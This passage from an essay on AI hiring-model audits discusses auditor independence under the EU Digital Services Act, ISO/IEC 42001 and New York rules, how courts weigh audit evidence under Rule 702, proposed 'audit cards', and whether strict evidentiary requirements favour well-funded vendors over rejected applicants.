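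| EU Digital Services Act | Whether very large online platforms meet their legal duties, including on risks from their algorithms | No related consulting for a year before or after the audit, no more than ten years in a row, and no fee that depends on the result |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | How an organisation manages its AI systems | The certifying body must be impartial |

An ISO certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI risks, not that a particular model is accurate or fair. The EU rules best protect the auditor's independence, but under all three the company still normally chooses and pays the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues warn that companies could shop around for a favourable opinion, and suggest licensing or accrediting auditors. One auditor in their study "passed" tools even when data on the sex or race of most applicants was missing, and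 they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Rule 702 doesn't require an expert to be independent, so a financial connection usually affects how much weight the testimony gets. Poor methods are more likely to keep it out. A New York audit could therefore meet every rule on independence and still be excluded because of its methods. An expert paid by a rejected applicant could give admissible testimony if the methods were sound.

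No common standard yet specifies what a model audit must report. Goyal and colleagues describe a proposal for auditors to publish "audit cards" that include the type and level of access they had. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their access and methods. This would take little effort and would be an improvement, because an audit that finds no problems means much less if the auditor could only send queries through an interface that the company controlled.

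### Do strict requirements favour the richer side?

If judges require placebo tests, fresh data and replication, they may shut out the people whom discrimination law is meant to protect. A rejected applicant can't pay for months of expert work, and a large vendor can hire several statisticians to criticise whatever she produces.

The objection has some force, but many of the requirements are easy to meet. The paired-name audit needs only 4,000 queries, and writing down the claim beforehand and saving every output takes almost no work. The harder requirements, such as access to an old version of the model, often depend on the vendor, but a judge can order the vendor to preserve that version and run the expert's CVs through it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could sometimes trade one resource for another, such as more queries in return for less access. In their experiments,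 this would have worked for measuring a fairness gap but not for detecting swapped answers.

Lax requirements can favour the richer side even more. If the hiring model's true gap is one percentage point, each audit like the invented one has about a 60% chance of missing it. A vendor that commissions five independent audits has a 99% chance of getting at least one clean report, which it can publish while keeping the others private. Requiring both sides to disclose every audit they commissioned to support a claim would mostly constrain the side that can afford several.

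The objection is harder to answer for evidence about a model's internals, because few experts can produce it and developers control access to the models. An applicant with little money can still make a narrower claim, for example that version 3 scored these 2,000 CVs differently when only the names changed. A judge shouldn't exclude that evidence just because a richer party could have found out why the scores changed.
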